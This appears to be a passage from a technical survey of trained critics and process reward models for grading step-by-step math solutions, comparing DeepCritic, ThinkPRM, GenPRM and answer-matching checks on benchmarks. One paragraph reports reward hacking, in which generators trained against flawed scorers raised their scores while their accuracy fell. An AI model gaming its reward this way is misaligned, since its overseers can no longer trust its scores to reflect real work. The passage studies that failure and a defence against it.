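A scorer that outputs only numbers must judge each step in a single pass and gives no reasons, so researchers have trained scorers that write a critique before each verdict. Some of these started from ordinary chat models. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025) started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose critiques mostly repeat the solution's argument and then approve it.

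Yang and colleagues first needed examples of better critiques. They took solutions from PRM800K, which has human marks for each step, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique them one step at a time. The same model then wrote a second critique, which either checked the step by a different method or looked for faults in the first critique. They sampled this second critique 16 times and picked one at random from those whose verdict matched the human mark. They kept a solution only if they had a matching verdict for every step up to the first error. The 72B model then merged the two critiques of each step into one text that reads as if a single reader had paused and checked again.

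This produced about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions. The first critique was right on most steps, but it was wrong on 565 of the 4,100 flawed steps and 738 of the 23,706 sound ones. Those cases give the model being trained examples of a critic correcting its own mistake.

Supervised training on these critiques raised the model's average over the four ProcessBench groups from 32.7 to 52.4. (These averages come from the published group scores, since Yang and colleagues' own average includes two other test sets.)

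In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote several critiques of each solution. Each critique received a reward of 1 if it named the first wrong step, or correctly found no error, and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues ran this stage separately on two datasets. The average rose to 66.3 with 40,700 solutions from PRM800K and to 61.9 with 14,200 automatically labelled solutions. Their automatic labelling rule was stricter than Math-Shepherd's. A step counted as the first error only if every completion from that step and from all later steps failed, while more than half of the completions from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded wrong solutions that did not fit this pattern.

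Rewarding a critic for finding the right step number does not guarantee that its explanation is sound, as the example Yang and colleagues chose to showcase their critic illustrates. The problem asks for four consecutive positive even integers, starting at x, whose sum is a perfect square y². The solution derives y² = 4x + 12 and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The trained critic rejects this step on the ground that y only has to be even. But x is even too. Writing x = 2m and y = 2k gives k² = 2m + 3, so k is odd, and both y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are multiples of 4. The claim is therefore true, although the solution argues for it poorly, and the critic's reason for rejecting it is wrong.

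### ThinkPRM and GenPRM: starting from a reasoning model

DeepCritic's first stage trains a chat model to reason at length about solutions it didn't write. Khalifa and colleagues skipped most of that training by starting with models that already reason. Three of their base models were R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model. The fourth was QwQ-32B-Preview.

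The training data came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which critiqued solutions from PRM800K. A critique was kept only if it gave a readable verdict on each step, every verdict matched the human mark, and it stayed under a length limit. Collection stopped at 1,000 critiques, which contain about 8,000 step labels. Training was supervised, with no reinforcement learning, and took about four and a half hours on a single GPU for the largest model.

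The resulting scorers are called ThinkPRM. All four models improved on the olympiad-level groups of ProcessBench, and the smallest, which had been almost useless as a critic, gained more than 70 points. Much of the improvement came from the models giving a verdict more often. The untrained 14B model's wrong critiques often ran to 7,000 or 8,000 tokens, while the trained one usually wrote between 1,000 and 5,000. QwQ-32B-Preview, however, produced slightly more unreadable verdicts after training.

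Khalifa and colleagues also trained a scorer that outputs only numbers, using the same base models and all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM, trained on about 1% as many labels, beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. The comparison slightly favors ThinkPRM because its base model had already learned to reason from a lot of other data.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, also started from R1-Distill models, but they used no human marks. They labelled steps from completions and changed the rule to ask how much a step improved or damaged the chance of success. If MC(before) is the share of completions that reach the right answer from just before a step, and MC(after) is the share from just after it, the step's relative progress is

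P = MC(after) / MC(before)

A step gets a label of 1 if P, the success rate of completions after the step divided by the rate before it, is at least 0.8. Suppose 60% of completions succeed before a step and 30% after it. P is 0.5, so the label is 0, whereas Math-Shepherd's hard label would be 1 because some completions still succeed. Requiring every step to raise the success rate (P above 1) worked worse. On hard problems, where few completions succeed, up to 128 completions were sampled per step to make the estimate more stable.

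QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview, then wrote the training critiques. For each step, it wrote an analysis and a short Python program to check the step, then read the program's output before giving its verdict. Zhao and colleagues threw out any solution where these verdicts disagreed with the labels from completions, much as the Qwen team had done. That removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

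GenPRM works the same way. It writes an analysis and a program for each step, reads the program's output, and gives the probability that the step is correct. A user can sample several critiques of each step and average their probabilities. Zhao and colleagues report that, with this averaging, the 1.5B version beats GPT-4o on ProcessBench and the 7B version beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

| Scorer | Base model | Training data | ProcessBench average | What it writes |
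|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | about 1.5 million examples | 73.5 | one number per step |
| DeepCritic-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4,500 critiques, then 40,700 solutions for reinforcement learning | 66.3 | a critique of each step, up to 8,192 tokens in training |
| ThinkPRM-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,000 critiques | ahead of a numbers-only scorer from the same base | usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution |
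| GenPRM-7B | R1-Distill, 7B | 23,000 examples | above 78.3 with several samples | an analysis and a program for each step |

### Noisy step labels

Labels from completions get worse as the completing model gets better at noticing and fixing mistakes. In a preliminary experiment, *Athena* (2025) used a 7B R1-Distill model as the completer, and more than 98% of steps were labeled correct because the model usually reached the right answer even from a wrong step. A scorer trained on such labels would have almost no errors to learn from.

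Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used seven ordinary Qwen models to label the test portion of PRM800K by the completion method. The labels were between 61% and 67% accurate when compared with the human marks, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

Their remedy has two parts. The first handles wrong steps that a completion later repairs. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checks whether each successful completion succeeded by explicitly revising the step in question. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, this raised label accuracy from 61% to 68%.

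The other part deals with sound steps that got a bad label because the completions went wrong later. A judge cannot easily detect these, since a later failure is not evidence about the earlier step. Xie and colleagues train a scorer on the labels and then run it on its own training data. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score and train again. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1.

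On 128,000 solutions, the average on ProcessBench was 30.4 with plain completion labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. The final score is nearly double the first, but it only matches the scorer trained on PRM800K in 2024 and is still 16 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mostly to the amount of data, because their scores rose steadily as they went from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions. The Qwen team's filter also used a judge ten times larger, which may be another reason. Retraining on the scorer's own judgements is also risky, because a confident mistake will overwrite a correct label.

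### Trained verifiers that run code

GenPRM runs programs at fixed points in its critique. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that chooses when to run code over several rounds of reasoning. It judges whole solutions and does not score individual steps.

The model checks each solution in two directions. The forward pass splits the solution into small claims, checks whether each follows from the earlier ones, and calls Python when a calculation needs testing. The backward pass works from the final answer back to the problem, looking for conditions that the solution ignored or never proved. Each pass ends in a verdict of true or false, and the probability the model gives to "true" is its confidence.

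Zhang, Fu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B. To create training data, they had a language model play both roles on solutions whose correctness they knew, and kept the transcripts that ended in the right verdict. They used 15,000 of these for supervised training and another 50,000 examples for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This method doesn't require correctness labels for individual steps.

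The verifier was tested by having it pick one solution out of 128 for each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its picks were right 79.0% of the time. The headline 25.2-point improvement is over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, which gives a whole solution one score without any reasoning. The fairer comparison is with Qwen3-4B itself, prompted with its long reasoning on, which reached 72.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which gives only numerical scores, reached 70.2%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it did best with 95.4%, against the verifier's 93.3%. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% amounts to two problems.

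The code accounts for only part of the gain. A version of the verifier without tools still clearly beat the base model. So did the two-way checking procedure without any training, by up to 2.6 points on one test set.

### Small trained scorers against large prompted models

A small trained scorer is hard to compare fairly with a large prompted reasoning model because the published scores are based on different numbers of attempts. The table gives the ProcessBench results and the number of attempts for each. The averages for DeepCritic and R1-Distill are again calculated from the group scores.

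| Critic | Attempts | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 1 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 8 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepCritic-7B | 1 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 57.2 | 66.3 |
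| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 1 | 71.9 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 61.3 |
| Xie and colleagues' 7B scorer | 1 | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |

On this benchmark, a small trained scorer can match an early open reasoning model. The 7B Qwen scorer, which writes no reasoning, beat QwQ-32B-Preview with eight votes on both olympiad-level groups and trailed it on the two easier ones. DeepCritic, with a single critique, was within a few points of QwQ-32B-Preview on the olympiad groups but 14 points behind on GSM8K. Both scored well below o1-mini, which led even the 72B scorer by almost 10 points.

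DeepCritic's advantage over a prompted reasoning model of the same size shrinks with more attempts. Averaged over Yang and colleagues' six test sets, DeepCritic scored 67.1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 63.4 with a single attempt, but 70.5 and 69.9 when each model had eight votes. Running the reasoning model eight times, without the special training, gave most of the same benefit. Khalifa and colleagues found a more robust gain from training when they held the number of tokens equal, with ThinkPRM scoring 7.2 points higher than its untrained base on part of ProcessBench.

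ProcessBench may also overstate the trained scorers' accuracy, because Qwen models wrote some of its solutions as well as the Qwen team's training data. DeepCritic, ThinkPRM and GenPRM all came out before Hard2Verify, so their published scores are weak evidence of how they would handle proofs by stronger generators. For checking such proofs, a strong prompted reasoning model is the safer choice on present evidence.

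### Cost, and where scorers keep an advantage

A numbers-only scorer writes no text, and scoring every step of a ten-step solution takes hardly more compute than scoring the last one. A critic that writes its reasoning takes far more. Zhang, Fu and colleagues measured an average of 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds per verdict for their untrained base model, on one GPU handling 128 cases at a time. Their trained verifier took 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds, and either of its two passes alone took about half of that.

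The difference matters most when many solutions to one problem need to be judged. To choose among 128 solutions, the full verifier writes about 1.07 million tokens of critique per problem. It scored 6.6 points higher on MATH500 than a prompted base model that writes about a third as much. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reads each of the 128 solutions once, and scored 2.2 points lower than the base model.

Beam search needs even more scores. The generator proposes several possible next steps, a scorer rates each partial solution, and only the best few continue. With 32 candidates at each of ten steps, the scorer must produce 320 scores per problem. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a small enough critic can do this, using the 1.5B version of ThinkPRM to guide a 3B generator on 100 competition problems. It beat scorers that output only a number, but at a thousand tokens or more per score, such a search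 soon takes more compute than generating the solutions.

Good error detection helps less than expected when choosing among finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team had scorers pick the best of eight solutions on seven test sets. The scorer trained on completion labels picked right answers slightly more often than the one trained on human marks, 65.9% to 64.9%, although it was far worse at locating errors. This test counts only the final answer, so a scorer isn't penalized for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right one. Taking the most common answer, without a scorer, gave 66.2%, while the team's finished 7B and 72B scorers reached 67.6% and 69.3%. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the generator, Xie and colleagues' scorer reached 75.9%, against 75.8% for the most common answer.

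The best way to combine step scores depends on the training labels. Scores learned from human or judge labels estimate whether each step is correct, so multiplying them or taking the lowest works well. Scores learned from completions estimate the chance of finishing correctly from a given step, and the Qwen team got better results with these by using only the last step's score.

Reinforcement learning is the other use for step scores that take little compute, since training a generator can require millions of them. It is also where a scorer's flaws matter most, because the generator can learn to exploit them. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) saw generators' scores from existing scorers rise during training while their accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking. They trained a scorer that outputs only numbers to estimate h(t), the probability that the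 solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it was on track until then. The probability of a correct answer after T steps is then the product of 1 − h(t) over all steps, and the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)).

If the estimates for three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41, and most of the penalty falls on the third step. Because the step rewards add up to the logarithm of that chance, a generator cannot raise its total by padding the solution with good-looking steps. In their experiments, this scorer resisted reward hacking better than the others, and the generators did about as well as those trained by checking answers against a key. However, they trained it on Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from the same noisy completions that Xie and colleagues set out to correct.

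## Checking by solving the problem again: how it works and what it cannot find

A critic can check a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing results, which is called re-solving, or by testing each step without knowing the answer. Benchmark scores do not show which method a critic used, because both produce the same kind of verdict. A critic that only compares final answers is no use on problems it can't solve, and it accepts any bad argument that reaches the correct answer.

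### Testing a step and re-solving

QwQ-32B-Preview tested a step in the cosine solution by trying θ = 30° and rejected the false identity. A single counterexample refutes a claim about every angle, so the model did not need the value of n.

A critic that solves the problem again would find that n is 152 and reject the solution because it leads to 28. This would not identify the first flawed step. To find that step, the critic would have to compare its own working with the solution line by line, and a line that differs may belong to another valid method.

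Critics often solve the problem again without being told to. The standard prompt used by Zhou and colleagues asks the critic to identify mistakes and explain its verdict, but not to produce a solution. In one problem they describe, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of which are the same colour. The bags match only if he returns one of those two, so the probability is 2/6 = 1/3.

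The solution under review gave 1/3. GPT-4o, as critic, accepted that there were six possible outcomes and that two of them were favourable, but rejected the solution because its own answer was 1/5. Dividing two by six would have shown that 1/3 was correct, but GPT-4o relied on its own wrong answer instead.

Another of their cases shows the opposite failure. Paul and Jesse each pick a number from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The right answer is 13/18, because the sum is even in 26 of the 36 cases: 25 where both pick odd primes and one where both pick 2. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a solution that contradicted itself and ended with a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected it and worked out 13/18.

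The same critic, Qwen2.5-72B, then read GPT-4o's solution, which omitted the case where both pick 2 and gave 25/36. This time it followed the solution's tidy argument, repeated the omission, and accepted every step and the answer. It had shown that it could solve the problem, so comparing its own answer with GPT-4o's would have exposed the error.

### What answer matching predicts

In answer matching, the purest form of re-solving, the critic solves the problem and accepts the solution only if the final answers agree. Two numbers are enough to predict its results: the probability p that the critic solves the problem correctly, and the probability m that the critic and the generator give the same answer when both are wrong.

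If the solution's answer is right, the critic accepts it only when its own answer is right too, so the acceptance rate is p. If the solution's answer is wrong, it gets through only when the critic is also wrong, with probability 1 − p, and makes the same mistake, with probability m. This gives

acceptance rate = p

error-detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)m

Here "error" means a wrong final answer. The table works through four invented cases.

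| Chance of solving (p) | Chance that wrong answers coincide (m) | Acceptance rate | Error-detection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A critic that solves 80% of problems and rarely gives the same wrong answer as the generator catches 98% of wrong answers but rejects 20% of the right ones. If it solves only 40%, it still catches 94% of wrong answers but rejects most of the right ones. Answer matching on hard problems should therefore produce many false alarms and few missed errors, as long as the two models seldom give the same wrong answer.

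The last row describes a critic that never gets the right answer, on questions with three possible answers. Each question has two wrong answers, so two wrong choices made at random match half the time. The critic rejects every right answer and half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. In general, balanced accuracy falls below 0.5 when p is less than m/(1 + m). With m = 0.5 that limit is 1/3, the success rate of guessing at random among three options.

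Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why some of their critics did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions in ordinary language, some of which offer only "yes", "no" and "uncertain". They mistakenly write that the critic still identifies some wrong answers when it and the generator pick the same wrong answer. The critic would accept the solution in that case, and it catches the error when the two wrong answers differ. With three options each case happens half the time, so their error-detection rate of 0.5 is still right. They did not see below-chance results in mathematics or on ten-option questions, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

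One of their examples gives four statements about mammals and teeth, including that platypuses are mammals, and asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The reference answer is "uncertain", presumably because none of the statements rules out an animal being both. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, found the solution's reasoning mostly correct but rejected the solution because the critic itself had answered "no".

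Pure answer matching can't explain all of the results, though. Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Answer matching would give that figure only if (1 − p)m were 0.83, so the critic would have had to fail on at least 83% of those problems and give the generator's wrong answer in at least 83% of its failures. That is hard to believe for problems with open-ended answers. More likely, the critic often accepted a wrong answer it had not reached itself, as it did with 25/36.

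### When two models make the same mistake

Wrong answers can coincide much more often than random guessing would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from hundreds of models. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

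Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A stronger critic is wrong less often, but its remaining mistakes are therefore more likely to match those of a strong generator. Open-ended problems allow more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions, so these figures probably overstate m for mathematics.

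Kim and colleagues also used one model as the judge of the others, with its answers as the key, which amounts to answer matching. On Helm, each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

The simple formula misses part of this because it uses the same p for every solution. The critic tends to do better on problems that the generator gets right. Suppose that a generator is right on 60% of problems and the critic on 80%. The critic might be right on 95% of the problems that the generator solves, which leaves it right on 57.5% of the others. If m is 0.6, the critic accepts 95% of right answers and catches 1 − 0.425 × 0.6, or about 75%, of wrong ones. The simple formula would have given 80% and 88%. Using the share of solutions that the critic accepts to estimate the generator's accuracy would give about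 67% instead of the true 60%.

Adding critics doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the problems on which a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer the "shared-error floor", since no check based on agreement can flag them. Its panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on none of 530 mathematics problems.

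In one of the six cases, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole where the reference answer was 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. In another, all four made the same mistake in counting a machine's revolutions and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. These mismatches came from shared conventions and assumptions rather than arithmetic errors. The mathematics result is more encouraging, but it covers only problems that have an answer to compare.

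### Wrong steps behind right answers

Even a critic that always solves the problem correctly would miss flawed reasoning that leads to the right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with rewards for correct final answers only. Four annotators sorted the flaws in its solutions to competition problems into six kinds.

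| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization from a few cases | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares n² + n even for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused working, suddenly writes x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
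| Error that does not affect the answer | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Answer matching finds none of these errors. A critic that compares its intermediate results with the solution's would find that x should be 5, but the other examples contain no wrong values, so they need another kind of check. The critic can test digit cancellation on 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, just as the false cosine identity failed at 30°.

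Step testing has limits too. Substituting numbers can show that a claim is false, but the claim about n² + n is true for every n, so substitution can't reveal that the argument fails to prove it. The critic has to ask whether three cases are enough for a proof.

One solution printed by Mang and colleagues has three of these flaws. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a given equation, and the answer is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tries two other pairs, which fail. It then writes down the right pair without deriving it, checks it only for n = 1 and calls it a solution. It tries to prove that there are no others, mistakes f(f(n)) for n², and concludes that the equation fails for its own pair, but still ends by stating that this pair is the only solution. A critic that knew the answer and looked only at the last line would accept the solution.

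The model may have known some of the answers without deriving them. When the researchers made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. The figure was 83% for problems where it had written a miracle step and 63% for problems where its solution had other flaws. The researchers take this as a sign that it had memorized answers, though having the right answer among 64 candidates is a weak form of recall. A critic can also match a solution's answer to one it has memorized, so its acceptance rate may be higher than its ability to solve new problems would suggest.

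Stronger models also reach right answers by bad reasoning. The researchers picked 32 questions where the small model's correct answers had all rested on flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. They found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions prone to this problem.

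In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with right answers from Llama and Qwen chat models. The share with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty, as it does in ProcessBench, and choosing among more attempts did not eliminate such solutions. They ignored minor slips that had no effect on the answer, so a stricter reader would count more flaws. They did not test reasoning-trained models.

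How much these flaws matter depends on which errors count as flaws. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning traces that contain an error but reach the right answer. In eight, the model abandoned the line of thought containing the error or repaired the error before concluding. Seven had errors in side claims, and seven had numerical or algebraic errors too small to change the conclusion. Only two had a serious failure in the argument for the answer. Someone who only needs the answer can ignore most of these errors, but someone checking a proof or collecting examples of good reasoning may not be able to. Giving the critic the reference answer would not help it find any of these errors, because the final answers are all correct.

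### The best score that answer matching could reach

ProcessBench counts a solution as flawed if any step is wrong, even if the final answer is correct. This limits how well answer matching can do. Zheng and colleagues do not calculate the limit, but it follows from their published counts.

Imagine a critic that solves every problem and, whenever a solution's answer is wrong, names the first wrong step perfectly. It passes every solution with a right answer. Its accuracy on sound solutions is therefore 100%, but it misses every flawed solution that reaches the right answer. In the Omni-MATH group, 500 of the 759 flawed solutions have wrong answers, so its accuracy on flawed cases is 500/759, or 65.9%. Its balanced F1 is

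2 × 65.9 × 100 / (65.9 + 100) = 79.4

The table gives the same calculation for all four groups, next to the scores of o1-mini.

| Problems | Right answers with a flawed step | Flawed solutions in total | Best score for answer matching | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 207 | 98.3 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 594 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 661 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
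| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 759 | 79.4 | 82.4 |

On the two olympiad-level groups, o1-mini scored higher than a perfect answer matcher could, so it must have checked some steps. It located the error in 74.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, or about 568. Only 500 of the flawed solutions had wrong answers, so at least 68 of the errors it located were in the 259 with right answers. If it located the error in only 90% of the wrong-answer solutions, that number rises to 118. On OlympiadBench, it located 80.2% of errors, including at least 30 in the 161 flawed solutions with right answers.

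Lucky objections are unlikely to explain this. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini rejected about 8% of the sound solutions. If it had objected at the same rate to the 259 flawed solutions with right answers, it would have raised about 21 objections, and some of those would have named the wrong step.

Errors in the labels are a more serious concern, because the annotators often disagreed at first about flawed olympiad-level solutions. The 1.1-point gap on OlympiadBench is too small to mean much on its own. The 3-point gap on Omni-MATH is stronger evidence, but it also depends on those labels. However, the comparison favors answer matching, since no real critic solves every problem or locates every error.

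o1-mini beat the limit, so it cannot have relied only on matching final answers. It may still have solved each problem itself and compared its intermediate results with the solution's, which would expose a wrong value even if the final answer is right.

A score below the limit doesn't show whether a critic was matching answers. The step scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located the error in 64.5% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, which answer matching can't do at all, yet it scored only 71.1 on Omni-MATH overall. An imperfect answer matcher would score about 63 on Omni-MATH if it solved 80% of problems, shared a wrong answer with the generator 10% of the time and located the error in 80% of the wrong solutions it caught. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 61.3, so its score alone doesn't show how it was checking.

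### Checking without an answer to compare

Most problems in Hard2Verify have no short answer to match, so a critic has to compare arguments or test steps. Pandit and colleagues used the benchmark to ask whether checking is easier than solving, by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge the steps of its own solutions. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a critic need not be as strong as the generator.

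However, a critic that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps that are correct, so its two shares are always equal. The comparison therefore shows only that the three models did better than blind acceptance, not that a model can check proofs it couldn't have written.

It may be hard to check a solution without knowing how to solve the problem. The ProcessBench annotators hesitated over solutions to problems they were unsure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. A checker can test an identity at 30° without knowing the answer, but often needs some idea of how the whole problem works to decide whether an assumption is justified or a case is missing.

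## Measuring how much of the gain comes from re-solving

Reasoning training could improve a critic by helping it solve more problems, test steps more carefully, or both. A benchmark score can't separate these effects. Researchers have tried to do so by checking critiques for signs that the critic solved the problem itself, changing the prompt, giving the critic the right answer, and comparing how well a model solves problems with how well it judges solutions to them. Most of this work used chat models or small reasoning-trained ones, and none of it measures how much of the gain comes from re-solving for a strong reasoning-trained critic on the first-error task.

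### Reading critiques for signs of solving

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and critic. For each of the 4,444 problems, every critic judged eight solutions from each generator, four right and four wrong where the generator had produced enough of both. Each critic gave about 533,000 verdicts in total.

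A critic can reject a correct solution because its own answer is wrong, as GPT-4o did with the coloured balls. To count how often this happens, they sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on correct solutions from each of their four difficulty groups and examined the rejections. For each critique, GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller chat model, checked whether the critic had produced a solution or claim of its own and whether that contained a mistake. Critiques that met both conditions counted as containing a solving mistake. The share of wrongful rejections with such a mistake rose with difficulty and was 39.1% on hard problems.

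The 39.1% figure covers only correct solutions that GPT-4o rejected, so it is not the rate at which critics re-solve hard problems. It leaves out cases where the critic solved the problem correctly and then accepted the solution, or caught a wrong answer that way. Without the rate of solving in those cases, we can't tell how many verdicts depended on re-solving.

The definition of solving is also very broad. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count partial and implicit solutions, including any statement about what is true or false in the problem. QwQ-32B-Preview's test of the cosine identity at 30° would probably count, because the critique states that the two sides differ. But that test checks a single step and doesn't require the answer to the problem.

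The percentage could also be too low, because Zhou and colleagues go by the final answer alone. Some of the "wrongful" rejections may be fair objections to bad reasoning, and those would not contain a solving mistake.

GPT-4o is also a chat model, and its critiques are short. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that it averaged 193 tokens to judge a solution and 482 to solve a problem. A critique 40% as long as a solution has little room for both a full solution and a review, so GPT-4o probably re-solved only parts of many problems. A reasoning-trained critic may write thousands of tokens before its verdict, which leaves room for both.

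A model can also do work that its written critique doesn't show. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning traces of four open reasoning-trained models and let them continue. On grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the trace left the error uncorrected and reached a wrong conclusion. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in another 20.1%.

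Phan and colleagues tested whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again when they wrote the answer. In one test they hid the question, so that the model had only the corrupted trace, and in another they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The silent recoveries persisted in both tests, and they take this as evidence of hidden error detection. However, a trace usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a model could still recompute the answer from it. Without planted errors, silent recovery occurred in no more than 1.9% of cases for any model.

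These models were continuing their own traces, not judging someone else's solution. But if a model can reach an answer that contradicts everything it has written, its written critique is an unreliable record of how it reached its verdict.

### Requiring the critic to solve first

Changing the prompt avoids having to interpret critiques. If a critic already solves every problem before judging, an instruction to do so should change little. Zhou and colleagues tested such a prompt with Qwen2.5-72B as the critic, on mathematics solutions from all 15 generators. The critic had to write its own solution and final answer, then refer to them in its judgement. They also tried a prompt, borrowed from earlier work, that asks the critic to act as a teacher grading the solution step by step.

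The critic showed the same main patterns under both prompts, passing more of the correct solutions as the problems got easier and catching fewer errors as the generators got stronger. Zhou and colleagues plot these results but don't report how many points the solve-first prompt added or subtracted. They also tested only one chat model, so the results don't show how the instruction affects a reasoning-trained critic.

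They did not test a prompt that forbids the critic from solving the problem. That ban would be hard to enforce on a reasoning-trained critic, since the open models that Khalifa and colleagues prompted often solved the problem even when asked only to check a solution.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, went further and trained a critic to solve first. Unlike the other critics in this section, theirs sees two responses to a question and picks the better one. They noticed that models often misjudge responses to problems they can solve. In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 10 when asked to solve the problem, but as a judge it rejected the response that gave 10 and praised one that halved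 the x-coordinate to get (2, 2) and a sum of 4.

They trained the same model by reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs of responses. The full reward gave half a point for solving the problem correctly and half a point for picking the right response. The table shows the results of removing either half. The middle column is accuracy on a set of pairs in which one response is objectively right, and the last column is the share of problems the model could solve but misjudged.

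| Reward used in training | Right response picked (%) | Solved problems misjudged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 | 37.3 |
| Solving only | 53.4 | 44.5 |
| Picking only | 62.5 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 21.1 |

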